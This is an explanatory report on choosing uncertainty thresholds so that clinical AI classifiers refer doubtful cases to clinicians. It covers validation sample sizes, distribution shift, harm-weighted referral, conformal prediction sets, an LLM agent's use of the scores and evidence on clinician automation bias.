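A clinic can act on MC dropout scores by choosing a threshold. Notes with uncertainty above it go to a clinician, and the model answers the rest. *Answer or Defer?* (2026) traces this idea to Chow's reject option, which treats it as a trade between errors and abstentions. A lower threshold catches more errors but takes more of the clinicians' time. Setting one involves five steps:

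1. Hold back labelled cases that played no part in training, and divide them into a validation set and a test set.
2. Choose a target, which can be the highest acceptable error rate among answered cases or the number of cases that clinicians have time to review.
3. Find the threshold that meets the target on the validation set.
4. Apply it unchanged to the test set, and count the referrals and the errors.
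5. Keep checking both after the clinic starts using the model.

A clinic that can review a fifth of its notes sets the threshold at the 80th percentile of uncertainty, which requires no labels. If it instead wants an error rate below 5%, it needs enough labelled errors to measure that rate.

Many studies stop before step 3. Sharma split the brain images into 4,979 for training, 1,109 for validation and 1,112 for testing, but ranked the test images by uncertainty and withheld the top 5%. This is a fair way to evaluate a score, but a hospital cannot rank today's patient against patients who have not arrived yet. It needs a fixed cutoff, and Sharma does not recommend one.

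### What 200 referrals achieve

Suppose a model classifies 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. The clinic refers the 200 most uncertain cases, which include 60 of the errors.

| | Referral by uncertainty | Random referral |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among 200 referred cases | 60 | 20 |
| Share of referrals that are errors | 30% | 10% |
| Errors among 800 answered cases | 40 | 80 |
| Error rate among answered cases | 5% | 10% |

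Random referral takes just as much of the clinicians' time and leaves the error rate where it was.

The number of remaining errors depends on how accurate the clinicians are. If they get all 200 referred cases right, the total falls from 100 errors to 40. If they get 85% right, they make 30 errors and the total is 70. The model was right on 140 of the referred cases, or 70%, so clinicians reduce the total only if they get more than 70% right. If cases were referred at random, they would have to get more than 90% right.

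Some notes, such as the psoriasis text that mentions only tiredness and malaise, are hard for clinicians as well as classifiers. Referral helps largely because the clinician can then do more, such as examine the patient's skin. A threshold on uncertainty ignores this. *Learned deferral* can account for it, because it trains the classifier and the referral decision together. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) says it was unknown how the two approaches compare.

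### How many errors the threshold rests on

The precision of a catch rate depends on the number of errors in the validation set, not the total number of predictions. CLIN-LLM's 240 validation texts contained five errors. Even if it had flagged all five, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate would extend down to about 48%, because a rule that catches 48% of errors has a 2.5% chance of catching five out of five ($0.48^5 \approx 0.025$).

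The table shows the intervals when a rule catches 60% of the errors.

| Errors in the validation set | Errors caught | 95% interval for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 15% to 95% |
| 10 | 6 | 26% to 88% |
| 50 | 30 | 45% to 74% |
| 100 | 60 | 50% to 70% |
| 500 | 300 | 56% to 64% |

A model that is right 90% of the time makes about 100 errors in 1,000 labelled cases, but one that is right 98% of the time takes about 5,000 cases to make that many. Confirming a strict target also takes many cases. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate among answered cases is below 1%, a clinic needs about 300 answered cases with no errors.

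A threshold tends to look somewhat better on the cases used to choose it than it will on new ones. A developer who tries many thresholds and keeps the one that just meets the target will often pick one that met it by luck. Step 4 is meant to reveal this, but CLIN-LLM skipped that step and reported an 18% flag rate on the same texts used to set the threshold.

### When the threshold stops fitting

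*Enhancing a deep learning model for pulmonary nodule malignancy risk estimation* set a threshold that flagged 10% of the lung scans in a Danish screening trial. The same threshold flagged 27% of scans from ordinary clinical practice, so a department that had planned to review 100 of every 1,000 scans would have had 270 to review.

The threshold still separated hard scans from easy ones. The model's AUROC for diagnosing cancer was 0.62 on the flagged clinical scans and 0.90 on the others. But it was 0.88 on all the scans together, and the increase from 0.88 to 0.90 was not statistically significant, so the extra reviewing brought little improvement on the scans left to the model. *Uncertainty-informed deep learning models enable high-confidence predictions for digital histopathology* reports a better result for images of lung cancer tissue, where thresholding also worked on data from several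 other institutions.

Unlike a rise in referrals, a change in how common the diseases are may give no warning. Suppose a model learned to distinguish dengue from typhoid during an outbreak, when the two were equally common and a certain description was nine times as likely in dengue. The model correctly gives dengue a probability of 0.90 for patients with that description. After the outbreak, typhoid is nine times as common as dengue, so only half of the patients with that description have dengue. The text has not changed, so the model still gives a probability of 0.90, and the spread across its stochastic passes is the same as before.

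The clinic can detect a rise in the error rate among unreferred cases only by checking some of them. Suppose it audits 100 of these cases, chosen at random, and raises an alarm if it finds ten or more errors. If the true error rate is still 5%, there is a 3% chance of a false alarm. If the rate has doubled to 10%, the chance of an alarm is only 55%. Auditing 300 cases, with an alarm at 23 or more errors, would catch the doubling more than 90% of the time.

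### Weighing errors by harm

AUROC and the area under the risk-coverage curve give a missed emergency the same weight as a misclassified rash. Suppose five of the 100 errors are missed emergencies, each 100 times as harmful as any of the other 95, for a total of 595 units of harm. A rule that catches 60 minor errors removes 10% of that harm. A rule that catches only 35 errors, including four of the emergencies, removes 72% but would score lower on the number of errors caught.

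To account for harm, a clinic can refer a case when the expected harm of letting the model answer exceeds the cost of a review, $c$:

$$\sum_{y} \bar p_y\, L(y,\hat y) > c$$

Here $\bar p_y$ is the averaged probability of diagnosis $y$, and $L(y,\hat y)$ is the harm of answering $\hat y$ when the patient has $y$. Suppose one patient has probabilities of 0.70 for eczema and 0.30 for psoriasis, and confusing the two does one unit of harm. Another has 0.97 for acid reflux and 0.03 for a heart attack, and missing the heart attack does 100 units. Answering with the more probable diagnosis has an expected harm of 0.3 for the first patient and 3.0 for the second. If the burden of a review equals 0.5 units of harm, the clinic should refer only the second patient, although the model is far more certain about that patient's diagnosis.

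This rule relies on small probabilities being accurate. If the model had given the heart attack a probability of 0.003 instead of 0.03, the expected harm would have been 0.3 and no clinician would have reviewed the case. Someone also has to decide that missing a heart attack is 100 times as harmful as confusing one rash with another. *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026) handles uncertain probabilities cautiously, judging each possible answer by its highest expected penalty across 21 scenarios.

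A separate threshold for each disease is a simpler option. In the earlier example of a model whose confidence is always 0.80, its dengue predictions were right 85% of the time and its typhoid predictions 35%. A single threshold would refer all 1,000 cases or none. Referring only the 100 typhoid predictions would catch 65 of the 200 errors and leave an error rate of 15% among the other 900 cases, compared with 20% across all 1,000.

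A strict threshold for predicted heart attacks, however, does not protect a patient whose heart attack the model classifies as reflux. To catch that error, the rule has to check the probability of a heart attack even when another diagnosis ranks first. Separate thresholds also require far more data. With 363 outpatient diagnoses and 50 errors for each, the validation set would need 18,150 errors. Developers can pool related diagnoses, or refer every prediction of a disease that is too rare to test.

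### Sets of diagnoses with a guarantee

Conformal prediction gives the clinician a set of diagnoses that contains the labelled one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It can use the averaged probabilities from MC dropout:

1. For each of $n$ labelled calibration cases, calculate one minus the probability that the model gave to the labelled diagnosis.
2. Sort these scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position $k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the allowed failure rate.
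3. For a new patient, include every diagnosis whose score is no higher than that.

With 99 calibration cases and $\alpha = 0.1$, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.65, each set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.35. Cases A and B then get the same set, psoriasis and chicken pox.

The guarantee follows from how the new patient's score ranks among the calibration scores. If the patient comes from the same population as the calibration cases, the score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds even for a bad model, though a bad model produces large sets.

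The guarantee holds only on average across patients. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) interprets a 95% set containing diseases B and D as a 95% probability that the patient has one of them, but the probability for a particular patient may be far from 95%. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) points out that the sets are most likely to omit the correct diagnosis when the classifier is confidently wrong. In case C, for example, the set contains only chicken pox, and no set could include mpox because it is not on the classifier's list of diagnoses.

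Even if prediction sets contain the right diagnosis for a promised share of all patients, the error rate can be higher among the cases the model answers. Suppose a clinic refers patients whose set contains several diagnoses and lets the model answer when the set contains only one. Of 1,000 patients, 400 get larger sets, all of which contain the right diagnosis, and 600 get a single diagnosis, which is wrong for 100 of them. The sets contain the right diagnosis for 90% of patients, as promised, but the model is wrong in 17% of the cases it answers.

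Calibrating separately for each diagnosis extends the guarantee to every disease, but rare diseases make the sets larger. A 95% guarantee needs at least 19 calibration cases of a disease. With fewer, the method must put that disease in every set, as *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* does with classes below its minimum. If 100 of the 363 outpatient diagnoses were that rare, every patient's set would contain at least 100 diagnoses.

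Even without this, a small calibration set can leave coverage below its target. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* that the usual guarantee also averages over many calibration sets, whereas a hospital calibrates once and then treats many patients. On images of colon tissue with a 90% target, 19% of calibrations with ten cases produced prediction sets that contained the correct label less than 85% of the time. Theory predicts 20% for ten cases, 11% for 50 and below 2% for 200.

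The only test found on medical text shows how uninformative valid sets can be. In *Uncertainty Quantification of Text Classification in a Multi-Label Setting for Risk-Sensitive Systems*, Hwang, Gudumotu and Ahmadnia (2023) used a naive Bayes classifier to sort medical transcriptions into eight specialties.

| Allowed error rate | Observed error rate | Average number of specialties in a set |
|---|---|---|
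| 1% | 1.4% | 7.0 |
| 5% | 5.3% | 6.1 |
| 10% | 10.0% | 4.0 |
| 20% | 19.4% | 1.0 |

The error rates are close to the method's target, but a set containing six of the eight specialties barely narrows the choice. A fine-tuned transformer would probably produce smaller sets.

### What an AI agent did with the scores

Some hospitals may send the scores to another program before a person sees them. *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents*, from July 2026, tested this with chest X-rays. A transformer looked for eight findings, such as fluid around the lungs. For each finding, an agent built on GPT-5.1 decided whether to accept the result or ask for a further check, such as a radiologist's second reading.

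Ranking by ordinary confidence gave an AUROC of 0.74 for detecting the classifier's errors, and adding the standard deviation over 30 stochastic passes raised it to 0.77. When the agent received the raw numbers, it caught 63% of the errors, no better than an ideal use of the ordinary prediction alone. When it instead received a simple flag for elevated risk, with a threshold fitted on validation data, it caught 79%.

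Much of this benefit came from the flag rather than from dropout. A flag that used only the ordinary prediction also raised the catch rate, by 11 percentage points, compared with 16 for the flag that used dropout. The headline result, a fall in confident misdiagnoses from 8.5% to 2.7% on the more uncertain half of findings, compares two agents that both received MC dropout information.

The agent also asked for more checks on those findings, 84% of the time with the flag and 66% when it had only the raw numbers. If the misdiagnosis rates are shares of all such findings, a quarter of the results it accepted from the raw numbers were wrong. At that error rate, accepting only 16% of results would have reduced misdiagnoses to 4.0%, so most of the fall came from accepting fewer results. A hospital would have to pay for the extra checks. The threshold maximised the sum of sensitivity and specificity,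 which takes no account of reviewers' time or of harm.

### What clinicians do

No study seems to have shown clinicians MC dropout scores from a text classifier, and there is little evidence about uncertainty scores of any kind. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI and found only two that tested the effect of showing the system's certainty. In one, diagnoses improved overall but got worse when the system was highly certain.

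The referral arithmetic above assumes that clinicians handle a referred case as they would without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians, who read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. The AI used X-rays, laboratory results and vital signs. For some clinicians, it withheld doubtful predictions and displayed a message that it deferred to them. The table covers the decisions on which the AI was wrong or withheld its prediction.

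| | Accuracy | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI prediction withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions stopped the overtreatment but not the undertreatment. Some clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the disease, although they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 among those who had, but this comparison was exploratory.

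The referral mechanism in this study was also better than any real one, because it used the true diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction. Only 11% of the predictions it withheld were right. With MC dropout, clinicians would also see wrong predictions that were not flagged because their uncertainty scores were low.

Simulations usually miss this effect. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, used emergency department records to simulate hiding predictions that were uncertain or probably wrong. When the model was better than the clinicians, using it selectively beat the clinicians alone and did not make decisions less fair. But the clinicians' decisions had already been recorded, so hiding a prediction could not influence them.

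Unflagged errors may be the greater danger, because clinicians can mistake a missing flag for approval. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026) showed five medical experts images of blood cells with a prediction and an uncertainty score, which did not come from MC dropout. The experts agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Half of the 30 responses concerned errors with low uncertainty, but the paper does not report them separately. The study also had no comparison without scores, so it cannot show whether the scores helped.

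Larger studies without uncertainty scores suggest how much a wrong answer can mislead clinicians. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI was right and 40.0% when it was wrong, and their confidence did not track the AI's accuracy.

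Suppose clinicians also glance at the 800 answered cases in the earlier example, which contain 40 errors. If they handled wrong suggestions as badly as the inexperienced mammogram readers did, they would correct only eight. A "low uncertainty" label could lead them to miss even more. A clinic that relies on this check should therefore have clinicians record their own diagnosis before they see the model's.

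Flagging too many cases can lead clinicians to disregard the flags. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found over-reliance in ten of 57 studies, but it also found clinicians who dismissed alerts or stopped trusting a system after seeing it make mistakes. In the example, the model was right in 140 of the 200 referred cases. A clinician who keeps seeing correct answers flagged may start approving them without reading the note, and the 60 errors among them would then go uncorrected too.
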